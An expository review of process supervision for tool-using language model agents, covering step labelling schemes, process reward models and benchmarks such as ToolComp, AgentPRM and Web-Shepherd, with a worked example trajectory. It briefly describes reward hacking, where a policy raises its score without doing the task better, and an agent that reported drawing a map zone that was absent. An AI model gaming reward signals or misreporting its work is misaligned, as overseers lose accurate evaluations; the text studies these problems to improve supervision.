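# Process supervision for tool-using language model agents

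## What does it mean to supervise the steps of an agent that uses tools?

Process supervision means training and checking language models by having a person or another model judge each step of their work. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. Researchers first compared the two on models that solve math problems in writing. More recently, they have turned to tool-using agents, which are language models that work on a task by calling external programs, such as a search engine or a database, and reading the results.

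Interest in supervising the steps has grown as tasks have become longer. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks. It found that in both training and testing, a single pass-or-fail verdict becomes less informative as the number of steps rises, and researchers respond by producing signals about the intermediate steps. If an agent fails after forty steps, the verdict alone doesn't show which step caused the failure.

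### Tool calls and the agent loop

A language model produces text, so it needs other software to look up a temperature or delete a file. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for developers who build on its Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract. The developer specifies which operations are available and what inputs each one takes, the model emits a structured request, and other software runs the operation and returns the result. The request is known as a tool call and contains the tool's name and the values of its parameters. For instance, a call for the weather in San Francisco names a weather tool and gives a location and a unit. The result, whether "15 degrees" or an error message, is known as the observation.

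The software then sends the model the conversation so far, including the observation, and the model either makes another call or writes its final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for the company's models. The tool may be as simple as a calculator, or it may be a specialist model built for one kind of work, such as translation or image generation. Many tools are now available to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools offered by independent servers. A tool ecosystem is a large, changing collection of tools by many independent authors.

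A common format for recording an agent's work comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a language model to alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is free text in which the model makes a plan, picks out a fact from what it has read or changes course. Thoughts don't affect the outside world, so only actions bring back observations. In the question-answering tests, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, or finish with an answer. A step is one round of thought, action and observation, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of steps from the task to the final answer.

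In an invented example of a trajectory, a user asks how many degrees warmer Madrid was than Oslo on the day in 2023 when a certain stock had its highest closing price. The agent has tools for stock prices, web search and weather.

| Step | Tool call | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stock tool: day of the highest close in 2023 | 12 July |
| 2 | Web search for the same day | An article confirming 12 July |
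| 3 | Weather tool: Madrid, 12 June | 29 °C |
| 4 | Weather tool: Madrid, 12 July | 34 °C |
| 5 | Weather tool: Oslo, 12 July | 21 °C |
| 6 | None: the agent subtracts and answers "13 degrees" | None |

In step 3, the agent put the wrong month in its call to the weather tool. The tool responded normally because the request was still valid. The agent noted the mistake in its thought at the start of step 4 and repeated the call with the right date.

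### Judging the result and judging the steps

Outcome supervision gives this trajectory full marks because 13 is correct, and it would give the same marks to a trajectory without the slip. If the agent had overlooked the slip, it would have answered 8 and scored zero for the whole trajectory, including the sound steps. Process supervision labels each step, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. Step 3 is plainly incorrect. Step 2 is harder to label because it added no new fact but made the date more certain, and labelling schemes differ on such cases.

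The result is not always the agent's final message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so researchers train models to predict it. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a whole trajectory, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. A general-purpose model can also score steps when prompted to. The term "step judge" covers both PRMs and prompted general-purpose models.

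*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using a set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a correct final answer rested on at least one faulty step. They were more interested in the second kind of error, because checking against an answer key exposes wrong answers but not bad reasoning behind correct ones.

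The choice of supervision affected the models' reasoning much more than their final answers. Models that learned from final answers alone got 23.5% wrong, and models that imitated human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. After reinforcement learning against final answers, a starting model that had seen only five worked solutions made faulty steps in 12.4% of the solutions with correct answers. The figure was 3.8% for a model trained with human step labels, though that model had also imitated the human solutions beforehand. When Uesato and colleagues kept the weaker starting model but rewarded it with an ORM's score instead of the final answer, its figure fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They found that the ORM's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from, but caution that this may be peculiar to the dataset.

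*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, much more human feedback and harder problems from the MATH dataset. Human labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and the supervision stopped at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A fixed model then wrote many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a reward model chose one. The PRM's choices were correct on 78.2% of the problems, and its lead over the ORM widened as the number of solutions grew. The two reward models had learned from different data, which made them hard to compare directly, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using the large PRM instead of humans to label them. Step labels again gave better results, at every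 amount of data they tried. Other researchers later extended the comparison to tools with ToolComp, a benchmark for multi-step tool use.

Work on mathematics has since moved partly back towards supervising outcomes. Software can check most final answers, and according to *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) most training of this kind now optimises the final answer alone. The two kinds of supervision have also become less distinct. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model learns to label steps although it is rewarded only for correctly predicting whether the final answer is right. After training on 3,200 solutions, it scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a mathematical solution. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus scored lower when prompted to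 do the same task. These results don't show whether a final answer reveals as much about the steps when an agent uses tools.

### What step scores are for

Step scores have three main uses: choosing among finished trajectories, training the agent, and checking the agent while it runs.

The usual way of choosing is best-of-n. The agent attempts the same task n times, a scorer ranks the n trajectories, and the user gets the top one. A PRM scores each step, so someone has to decide how to turn those scores into one for the whole trajectory. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step is correct. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) built PRMs for web shopping and text-based games and used the score of the last step. The choice matters for an agent that corrects itself. Suppose a PRM gives 0.95 to five steps of the Madrid trajectory and 0.1 to step 3. The product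 is about 0.08, which would rank the trajectory low despite its correct answer, while the last step still scores 0.95.

Training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and adjusts according to how they turn out. The policy is the model seen as a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far. The reward is a number that measures how well the model did. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average in the same situation. Xi and colleagues write it as A = Q − V, where V is the chance of eventual success before the agent chooses an action, and Q is the chance after it takes that action. If the agent had an 80% chance of success before step 3 and a 60% chance after asking about the wrong month, the advantage of that call was −0.2. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and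 less likely if it is negative.

The difficulty lies in estimating V. An older method, PPO, trains a second model for the purpose, usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same task with one another. The policy produces a group of trajectories, each receives a reward r, and the advantage of trajectory i is

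Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If three of four trajectories succeed (reward 1) and one fails (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the failure about −1.73. If all four succeed or all four fail, the rewards are equal and the group yields no signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses far more samples per task than other methods because each advantage depends on comparison with the other trajectories in the group.

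With outcome rewards, GRPO gives every step of a trajectory the same advantage. *VeriGate* (2026) starts from this limitation. If the Madrid trajectory is one of the three successes, the mistaken call for 12 June gets an advantage of +0.58, like every other step, and training makes that mistake slightly more likely. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused the success or failure.

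*DeepSeekMath* also contains a process version. A PRM scores each step, the scores are put on a common scale across the group, and a step's advantage is the sum of its own score and those of all later steps. If the five good steps score +0.5 each and step 3 scores −2, step 3 gets an advantage of −0.5 and step 4, the correction, gets +1.5. Step 2 gets 0 because the later mistake counts against it, even though step 2 did nothing to cause it. The signal is therefore finer but still inexact, and its quality depends on the PRM. A policy may also learn to raise the score without doing the task better, which is known as reward hacking. This is already possible in mathematics, where PRMs sometimes reward fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, as *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* notes.

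*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how early work used process reward models (PRMs) to rank finished solutions, and how later systems built them into the search, to drop weak partial solutions before the model developed them further. An agent checked this way while it runs could propose several calls and send only the best one, or hold back the call for 12 June until the date is right.

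### How a tool step differs from a line of mathematics

A line in a mathematical solution is text the model wrote, and a competent reader can judge it from the problem and the lines above. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) stress in *StepTool* that a tool step is a live interaction with something outside the model. Neither the agent nor a judge who sees the call before the result knows what will come back. A sensible search may find nothing. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of failures by hand and found that 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

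Calls also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows two error messages from a weather tool, one for a service outage and one for a call that lacked a location. The model receives both in the same form, flagged as errors, but the agent caused only the second. A judge that penalised every flagged error would punish agents for outages they didn't cause. It would also miss step 3 of the Madrid trajectory, where the agent was at fault but the tool returned no error.

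The agent could have taken a different route, such as asking about Oslo before Madrid or skipping the web search. A judge that compared its steps with one reference solution would count such harmless differences as mistakes. Sometimes the unforeseen route is better. Anthropic reports that on a flight-booking problem in a customer-service benchmark, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the user better than the expected solution, but failed the test as written. Xi and colleagues argue more generally that an agent's actions have no clear-cut correctness. For example, an agent that has to post a comment may first need to leave the page and log in, which looks like a step backwards but is unavoidable. Xi and colleagues would score actions by how close they bring the agent to the goal and how much progress they make.

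Their other example is a wrong click on a website, which the agent can undo with the back button. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) start from nearly the opposite observation in *AgentProcessBench*, a benchmark of human-labelled agent steps. In mathematics a solver can go back and correct an error, whereas an agent may already have sent the email or deleted the file. Each observation is true of the tools it describes. Step 3 was easy to repair because asking about the weather changes nothing. If it had been a non-refundable booking for 12 June, a second call with the right date would have left the user with two tickets. For calls of that kind, a score that arrives after the trajectory has ended is useful for training but comes too late to help the user.

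The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's blog describes optional hints that a tool's author can use to declare that the tool only reads data, that its changes may be destructive, or that repeating a call is safe. An application can use these hints to ask the user for confirmation before a deletion but run a harmless query without asking. If the hints are missing, the standard's defaults are that the tool's changes may be destructive and that repeating a call may be unsafe. Many servers omit the hints, and a server can declare a tool read-only even if it deletes files, so the standard requires applications to distrust the hints unless they trust the server.

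## How is a step judged, and where do the labels come from?

To stop a harmful call, a judge has to assess it before it runs, but much of the evidence about a call is available only in the observation that follows. Anyone who labels steps therefore has to decide what the judge may see, as well as how much of the trajectory one label covers, what scale to use, and who or what assigns the labels. Researchers have made these decisions so differently that the same step can get full marks under one scheme and zero under another.

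### How much one label covers

The smallest unit in use is a single choice inside a call. *ToolPRM* (2025) describes a PRM that scores each function name and argument value as the model writes it, because one wrong value can make the whole call wrong. At step 3 of the Madrid trajectory, such a PRM could score the weather tool and the city as correct and the date as wrong. It would miss the fault in step 2, where the search call is well formed but unnecessary because the agent already had the answer.

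In *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), annotators gave separate labels to the thought, the tool name and the tool's input. The researchers trained some PRMs on these component labels and others on whole-step labels, with and without the observation. The PRM trained on whole steps with observations was best at picking a trajectory with a correct answer, succeeding 60.25% of the time, against 45.70% for components without observations. Nath and colleagues suggest that labels for small components are noisier, which is plausible, though they didn't test it.

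A judge that sees the observation can score a call only after the call has run. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores calls this way, which helps to detect a search that found nothing but is too late to prevent a deletion. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) scores a proposed click before the browser carries it out, so the agent can still choose another. Its judge has to predict what the click will do, and it sometimes predicts badly. One kind of error was giving a low score to scrolling down a page when the next screen held the information the agent needed.

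### Right, wrong and in between

The simplest scale has two values. In ToolComp, an annotator marks a step correct if it is a reasonable action towards the final answer and incorrect if it is not. An annotator would probably mark step 2 correct, because checking the date again is reasonable. The annotator must also rewrite an incorrect step, and the agent carries on from the rewritten version. At step 3, the annotator would change June to July, the weather tool would return 34 °C and the agent would never need step 4. This procedure pairs each incorrect step with its correction and stops one mistake from affecting the steps after it. However, it also leaves the data with hardly any examples of an agent noticing and repairing its own mistake.

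Fan and colleagues added a middle value in AgentProcessBench. A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Requesting a web page that turns out not to exist gets 0 if the address was valid, since the agent couldn't have known. Repeating a failed call without changing anything gets −1. Step 2 is close to the boundary between +1 and 0, because the definition of +1 includes information that meaningfully reduces uncertainty, while 0 covers redundant restatements. The agent learned nothing new from the search, so 0 seems to fit better. Step 3 gets −1. Step 4 gets +1, since the definition explicitly includes finding and correcting an earlier error.

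Fan and colleagues also have annotators give −1 to every later step that depends on a mistake, until the agent corrects it or turns to a part of the task that the mistake doesn't affect. If the agent had never noticed the wrong month, its call for Oslo on 12 July would still get +1, because it has nothing to do with Madrid. The subtraction would get −1 even though the arithmetic was right, because one of the numbers was wrong. In PRM800K, by contrast, labelling stopped at the first mistake, so the Oslo call would have had no label.

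Other three-way scales use the middle value for something else. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) built a PRM for agents that analyse data by writing code. Their scale gives 0 to an error the agent can't recover from, 0.5 to a correctable error, and 1 to a sound step that advances the solution. A typical step scored 0.5 uses a wrong file path or column name, so the code fails, and the agent reads the error message and tries again. Step 3 would probably get 0.5, although the weather tool gave no error message to learn from. Step 2 doesn't fit naturally on this scale, because it contains no error but doesn't advance the solution either. Pooling the two datasets by matching their middle values would mix useless steps with mistaken ones.

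Ma and colleagues judge each call on necessity, meaning whether it made substantive progress, and quality, meaning whether the agent used the tool correctly and with reasonable parameters. Each is a yes-or-no judgement, and the score is their product, so a call scores 1 only if it passes both. In their example, an agent asked about a nobleman's paternal grandfather searches for the man's father, which is the right first move, but then gives the father's name as its answer. The search still scores 1. In the Madrid trajectory, step 2 is a harmless double-check that fails on necessity, and step 3 has a wrong date and fails on quality. Both score 0, so the score doesn't distinguish between them.

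Papers define necessity differently. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) calls a tool call necessary if a competent model couldn't answer the question correctly without it. The judge, a small general-purpose model, is given the question, the type of tool and the tool's input, but not the earlier steps. It might well approve the web search in step 2, since a model can't be expected to give stock prices without a tool, and the judge's input doesn't show that the stock tool has already supplied the date. *ToolVision* (2026) defines necessity relative to the model, because a weak model may need a tool to read text in an image that a stronger one can read directly. It therefore compares how often the same model succeeds with and without tools.

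A labeller can compare two candidate actions at the same point instead of scoring a single step. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pairs a correct action with a plausible but incorrect one, and a judge has to identify the correct one. *ToolRM* (2025) trains on pairs of calls, which it labels by rules. Comparison avoids having to decide where neutral ends and incorrect begins, but the label then depends on the alternative. After step 1, the web search is worse than a weather call for 12 July but better than one for 12 June. A preference also doesn't establish that the better action is a good one.

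### Measuring progress

Kim and colleagues score a step by how much of the task is done. Their model first writes a checklist of subgoals for the user's request, then judges each item as done, not done or in progress. With L items on the list, the score is

score = (1/L) × Σ [P(done) + 0.5 × P(in progress)],

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each verdict. The researchers average this over five sampled judgements. They keep the subgoals coarse, so that an agent that applies two filters on a shopping site in an unusual order doesn't lose marks for it.

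A checklist for the Madrid task might have four items: find the date, find Madrid's temperature, find Oslo's temperature and report the difference. If the judge sees each observation and is certain of its verdicts, the score is 0.25 after step 1 and still 0.25 after step 2. After step 3 the Madrid item is at best in progress, so the score is at most (1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.375. The score then rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A judge that didn't notice the wrong month would give 0.5 after step 3, one step too early.

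These scores measure how far the agent has come, so the redundant search gets the same score as the call that found the date. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, address this by adding a reward for conditions the agent meets for the first time. The conditions concern evidence found and operations completed, and a language model writes them before training begins. Step 2 would not receive this reward. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) goes further and penalises each additional call that pursues a goal the agent has already met. But if the judge decided that step 3, the call for 12 June, was aimed at the right goal, it would credit the mistake and penalise step 4 as a repetition.

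Xi and colleagues replace the checklist with the agent's chance of eventual success. An action's promise is Q, the chance after the agent takes it, and its progress is its advantage. In their setting the agent receives a reward only at the end, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The chance of success before a step is then simply the chance after the previous one, so that

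progress of step t = promise of step t − promise of step t−1.

Their PRM outputs only the promise, but its training loss adds the squared error in the promise to the squared error in the change in promise from one step to the next. If the PRM overestimates the promise of two neighbouring steps by 0.1 each, the change between them is still correct, so only the first term penalises the mistake.

The table applies each scheme to the Madrid trajectory. The preference row assumes a reference route that goes straight from the stock tool to the weather tool, and has a pair only where the agent leaves that route. The last row uses invented chances of success: 0.5 at the start, then 0.75, 0.75, 0.625, 0.875, 0.875 and 1 after steps one to six.

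| Scheme | 1: find date | 2: search again | 3: wrong month | 4: repair | 5: Oslo | 6: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect, with rewrite | Correct | Correct | Incorrect | Never happens | Correct | Correct |
| Three-way, neutral in the middle | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Three-way, correctable error in the middle | 1 | Unclear | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Necessity × quality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (for the answer) |
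| Preference | No pair | Loses | Loses | No pair | No pair | No pair |
| Checklist score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Change in chance of success | +0.25 | 0 | −0.125 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.125 |

The schemes give step 2 different labels because its value depends on things the trajectory doesn't show. If the stock tool were often wrong, the check would raise the agent's chance of success and get a positive score in the last row. But even a useful check might not be worth making if every search cost a dollar. None of the labels includes a penalty for making a call, although some training rewards add one separately.

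Most schemes agree that step 3 is a mistake, but they differ on how much it should matter once the agent has repaired it. In the last row, the loss of 0.125 and the gain of 0.25 add up to +0.125. A correct call at step 3 would have scored the same if it had left the agent equally well placed, so the agent can't raise its total score by making mistakes and fixing them. Step 5, the Oslo call, is indispensable, but in the same row it scores 0, like the redundant search, because the agent was almost certain to make it anyway. A low progress score is therefore not evidence that the agent could have skipped the step.

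### Labels from people

Researchers still use human labels as the standard for checking other labels. For AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues recruited annotators with computer science degrees and at least a year's experience with language models, and had two of them label each trajectory. The two initially agreed on 89.1% of steps and settled the rest by discussion. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767, where 1 is perfect agreement.

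The annotators could also see labels from three language models, because the harder tasks had proved confusing without them in a pilot study. This could have led the annotators to copy the models. The final labels matched the models' labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign of independent judgement. The annotators did often overrule the models, but the suggestions could still have influenced some of their decisions.

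After three hours of training, Kim and colleagues' annotators each wrote 20 tasks for every website assigned to them and did the tasks themselves while software recorded each click. Managers reviewed the recordings and threw out 15% of the data. The project produced 851 tasks across 50 websites. This gave the researchers too few checklists to train on, so they had GPT-4o write more and ended up with about 3,600 checklists.

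### Labels from a stronger model

A model can replace human annotators and label far more steps. For their training data, Nath and colleagues had GPT-4o mark and rewrite the steps of a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They list relying on such data as a limitation, and expect that human data could make an agent more capable than the model that does the marking. Ma and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 both to produce the search trajectories and to label them. A model that misreads a search result while doing the task may misread it again when it labels the trajectory.

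The accuracy of such labels varies with the task and the preparation. Qiu and colleagues had one model find errors and sort them into categories. Human experts checked the categories, and a second model used them as worked examples when assigning the final labels. These labels agreed with human judgement in 86% of 100 spot checks, though with a sample of that size the true figure could be anywhere from about 79% to 93%. Even the low end is higher than the 67% to 72% in AgentProcessBench, but the tasks and scales differ, so the expert-checked categories may not be the reason.

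Model judges have particular trouble with what Qiu and colleagues call silent errors, where code runs without raising an error but produces a wrong result. In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map and saved the image. The zone was missing from the image, but a general-purpose PRM marked the step correct. Step 3 of the Madrid trajectory is the same type of error. To address this, Qiu and colleagues let their PRM run its own code and inspect the results before scoring the step.

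Qiu and colleagues tried three automatic filters to remove doubtful labels from their training data, but gained little. When the PRM chose among 16 attempts at a data-analysis task, the version trained on all the data scored 40.89%, while the filtered versions scored 39.34% to 40.00%. With four attempts, one filtered version scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one. The differences are small, and the researchers think the filters removed useful variety along with the errors.

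### Labels from a reference solution

If a dataset comes with a correct sequence of calls, a program can label an agent's calls by comparing them with it. Once someone has written the reference, each label takes almost no work, and the program applies the same rule every time. But the rule can be too loose. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) includes a reward for covering the calls in the reference, and counts a call as a match if it has the right function name and parameter names, even if the values differ. The call for 12 June has a city and a date, as the reference would, so it would get full credit for coverage. The method needs a further term, computed over the matched calls, to make up for this.

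*MATCH* (2026) points out another problem with partial credit. If a program adds up separate marks for the tool and its parameters, an agent can earn credit for good parameters sent to the wrong tool. *MATCH* therefore counts the parameters only if the tool's name is right. It then pairs each reference call with the agent's best attempt at it. In the Madrid trajectory, the reference call for Madrid would pair with step 4, leaving step 3 unmatched. Unmatched calls receive no credit and no extra penalty, so the wrong month would again count the same as the redundant search.

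Li and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the actions they collected as incorrect may be valid alternatives to the reference. They had three language models vote on every pair and sent some of the split decisions to people. Kim and colleagues found the same problem in web browsing, where one person clicks on a search box before typing and another types into it directly. They wrote rules for each kind of action to remove such harmless differences, but concede that the rules miss some. An agent with more tools that overlap in function will have more alternatives for such rules to miss.

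### Labels from repeated continuation

Researchers can estimate the chance of success without an annotator or a reference route, as long as they can check the final result. They restart the agent from a given point many times and count how often it succeeds. Suppose 6 of 8 continuations from just before step 3 end with the right answer, but only 5 of 8 from just after step 3, the call for 12 June. The estimated chance of success falls from 6/8 = 0.75 to 5/8 = 0.625, so step 3 scores −0.125.

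Eight continuations are far too few to rely on that number. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary between sets of eight, is about 0.23, so the step's true effect could easily be zero or positive. If the true chances of success were 0.75 and 0.625, the difference would be twice its standard error with about 108 continuations from each point. Labelling all six steps of the trajectory that precisely would require running the agent about 650 times.

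The version of the method that Xi and colleagues used as a baseline saves effort by giving a step the value 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. With 6 successes before step 3 and 5 after it, both points get 1, so the labels don't show the mistake. If the agent succeeds only one time in five from some point, 16 continuations will still include at least one success 97% of the time, so even a bad position like this will almost always get 1.

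Whatever the rule, the label depends on the agent as much as on the step. A strong agent will nearly always recover from asking about the wrong month, so the mistake will barely lower its chance of success, while a weak agent may never notice it. Labels can therefore go out of date as the agent improves, and with a very weak agent they may contain no information. When Zhang and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model attempt several long tasks, 96.5% of its attempts failed, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts contained no successes. Yet human annotators and a language model found useful signs, such as a valid operation or some progress, in 72.2% of the actions in the failed attempts. A checklist can reward those actions even when there are no successes to count.

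Repeated continuation also requires restoring the same situation each time. In a simulated shop, the program can restore the basket and the page. With live tools, a sent email can't be undone, a search engine may return different pages an hour later, and a service may charge for every call. Xi and colleagues tested their method on a simulated shop and two simulated games, which don't have these problems. Their formula for progress also assumes that an action always has the same result.

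Xi and colleagues did avoid the extra runs by using temporal-difference estimation, in which the agent completes each trajectory once and the PRM's own predictions help to label the steps in between. The label for a step is the PRM's current estimate for the step before, plus the changes in the estimate over the steps that follow, with each later change counting a little less. The last step takes the actual result as its label, which anchors the rest. At their chosen setting, and with no other discounting, a change ten steps later still counts for about 60% of its size. The agent never has to return to an earlier point, so the PRM could in principle learn from recordings of live tools. However, the labels may inherit the PRM's errors, particularly early in training when its estimates are poor.

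*TACO* (2026) uses a comparison that takes less compute. It asks the agent for an answer just before and just after a call, and scores the call by the difference in correctness. A call that turns a right answer into a wrong one gets a negative score. The scoring needs no judge. This suits cases where a single call settles the question. In the Madrid task, however, the agent could only guess until it had both temperatures, so the comparison would give nearly all the credit to step 5 and almost none to the call that found the date.

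### Results from AgentPRM and Web-Shepherd

Xi and colleagues tested AgentPRM on WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products; BabyAI, in which an agent moves objects around a grid; and TextCraft, which is based on Minecraft crafting recipes. They compared it with an ORM and with a process value model, which scores steps by promise alone. In the main test, the agent kept eight partial trajectories at a time, tried eight next actions for each, and continued with the eight resulting trajectories that the reward model scored highest. The agent and reward models were all built on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model.

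| Task | Trained agent, no reward model | ORM | Promise only | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (success, %) | 46.0 | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI (reward) | 67.4 | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft (success, %) | 29.8 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

AgentPRM's lead was large on WebShop and TextCraft. On BabyAI, the gap between AgentPRM and promise alone was less than a point on 90 test tasks, too small to mean much. Training AgentPRM without the progress term lowered its results on the agent tasks, which supports the idea that the change between steps carries information of its own. In best-of-n selection, AgentPRM matched the other reward models' performance with about an eighth as many attempts on average. On grade-school mathematics, its lead over the ORM shrank to half a point.

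Xi and colleagues also compared their labels with those from repeated continuation. Continuation used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, and led to slightly worse results (70.5% against 76.0% on WebShop in the same kind of search). However, the continuation method labeled a step 1 if any continuation from it succeeded, which may explain some of the gap. Labels based on the fraction of successes might have done better.

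Kim and colleagues trained Web-Shepherd on 9,473 actions by human experts and 30,960 rejected alternatives, most of them proposed by language models. They then built a test in which a judge scores one good action and four bad ones, and succeeds if the good one gets the highest score. The larger version of Web-Shepherd, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded on 95.7% of 69 steps from the WebArena benchmark and on 80% to 86% of 707 steps from Mind2Web, another benchmark. With the same checklists, GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, scored 53.6% on WebArena and 47% to 52% on Mind2Web. The checklists helped GPT-4o even though it had no special training, and without them its WebArena score fell to 37.7%. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, also did better when it could mark a checklist item as in progress, picking the right action 40.7% of the time, compared with 33.5% without that option.

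The bad actions in the test came partly from the same models as those in the training data, so Web-Shepherd may have learned to recognise patterns specific to those models. A trial on working websites is more convincing. At every step the agent proposed five actions, and the judge chose one to carry out. Web-Shepherd raised the number of completed tasks, out of 165, from 39 to 57 with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and from 52 to 65 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini did worse as the judge, raising its own total by one task and lowering GPT-4o's from 52 to 44, at about ten times the cost of Web-Shepherd.

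Kim and colleagues used the same data to train a version of the smaller, 3-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd that learned only to prefer one action to another. It did worse, especially on WebArena, whose websites were not in the training data, and it made little use of the checklist. The checklist can also be wrong, because a model writes it before the agent has seen the website. Some of Web-Shepherd's most common errors came from checklists that required a filter the site didn't have.

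## Does scoring steps work better than scoring the final answer?

AgentPRM beat an ORM in Xi and colleagues' tests, but those tests used a simulated shop and two simulated games. The most direct comparison using real tools is in ToolComp, which Nath and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published in January 2025. They built a benchmark with human labels on every step, trained several PRMs and an ORM, and measured how well each model could pick a correct trajectory from many attempts at the same task. The best PRM clearly beat the ORM, but only under one of the four rules they tried for combining its step scores.

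### The ToolComp benchmark

ToolComp contains 485 tasks and 1,731 step labels. Its 11 tools look up dates, weather and stock prices, search Google and Wikipedia, do calculations and run Python code, so the Madrid task would suit it. In every task, the agent must use the result of one call to work out the input to another. About 85% of the tasks need at least three tool calls, and about 20% need seven or more. Software can check the final answer, which is usually a number or a short string.

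The Enterprise subset has 287 tasks and gives the agent all 11 tools. The Chat subset has 198 tasks and gives the agent only Google search and Python, the tools most commercial chatbots have.

A language model drafted the tasks from examples, and people filtered them and removed ambiguities. For each task, the open model FireFunction-V1 wrote a plan, which an annotator checked and corrected. FireFunction-V1 then worked through the task under the label-and-rewrite procedure described earlier. It stopped when the annotator accepted its final answer or decided that it already had enough information. Each task therefore has step labels and a checked route to its answer. Finally, the researchers ran four leading models on the whole benchmark and rechecked every task where all four disagreed with the recorded answer.

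Nath and colleagues used the benchmark to test 16 models in two ways. In the first test, the models did the tasks and averaged 46.6% correct, with OpenAI's o1-preview highest at 61.8%. In the second, each model had to choose the better of two steps, a faulty one and the annotator's correction. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and inconsistent choices earned half a point, so guessing would score about 50%. The average was 67.5%, and o1-preview again led with 80.2%. The models often failed when the two steps differed only in the tool's input, which is the kind of mistake in step 3 of the Madrid trajectory.

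Models that judged steps better also tended to answer more tasks correctly. The correlation was 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none, but with only 16 models the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.86. The correlation also doesn't show that judging steps well helps a model find the answer, because a more capable model is likely to be better at both. There were large exceptions too. Llama 3.1 70B completed only 36% of the tasks but chose the better step 71% of the time, while GPT-4 completed 46% and chose the better step 60% of the time. The Llama models sometimes stopped early or put their tool calls in the wrong format. A model can evidently recognise a good step without being able to complete the whole task, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a small model as a step judge.

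The 2024 scores are out of date. At a later NeurIPS workshop, Nath and colleagues reported results for 20 models, and the frontier models among them averaged 55%. OpenAI's o1 has the top score, 70.1%, on Scale AI's *Agentic Tool Use (Enterprise)* leaderboard, which was last updated in July 2025, and o3-mini leads the *Agentic Tool Use (Chat)* leaderboard with 63.5%. Scale AI now lists both leaderboards as "legacy". Its research arm, Scale Labs, now tests tool use with a different benchmark, MCP Atlas, on which the leading model scores 88.1%.

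Nath and colleagues promised to release ToolComp when a model scored above 85% or at the end of 2026, whichever came first. No model on the two leaderboards has reached 85%, and the dataset did not appear to be public in early December 2026. So other researchers can't yet repeat the comparison of reward models on the same tasks.

### The comparison of reward models

To build training data, Nath and colleagues generated 75,000 new tasks and kept those on which four different models gave the same answer. GPT-4o then corrected Llama 3.1 8B's attempts at them. The PRMs learned from 14,932 faulty steps paired with their corrections, and the ORM learned from 11,654 whole trajectories paired with their corrected versions. All the reward models started as copies of Llama 3.1 8B.

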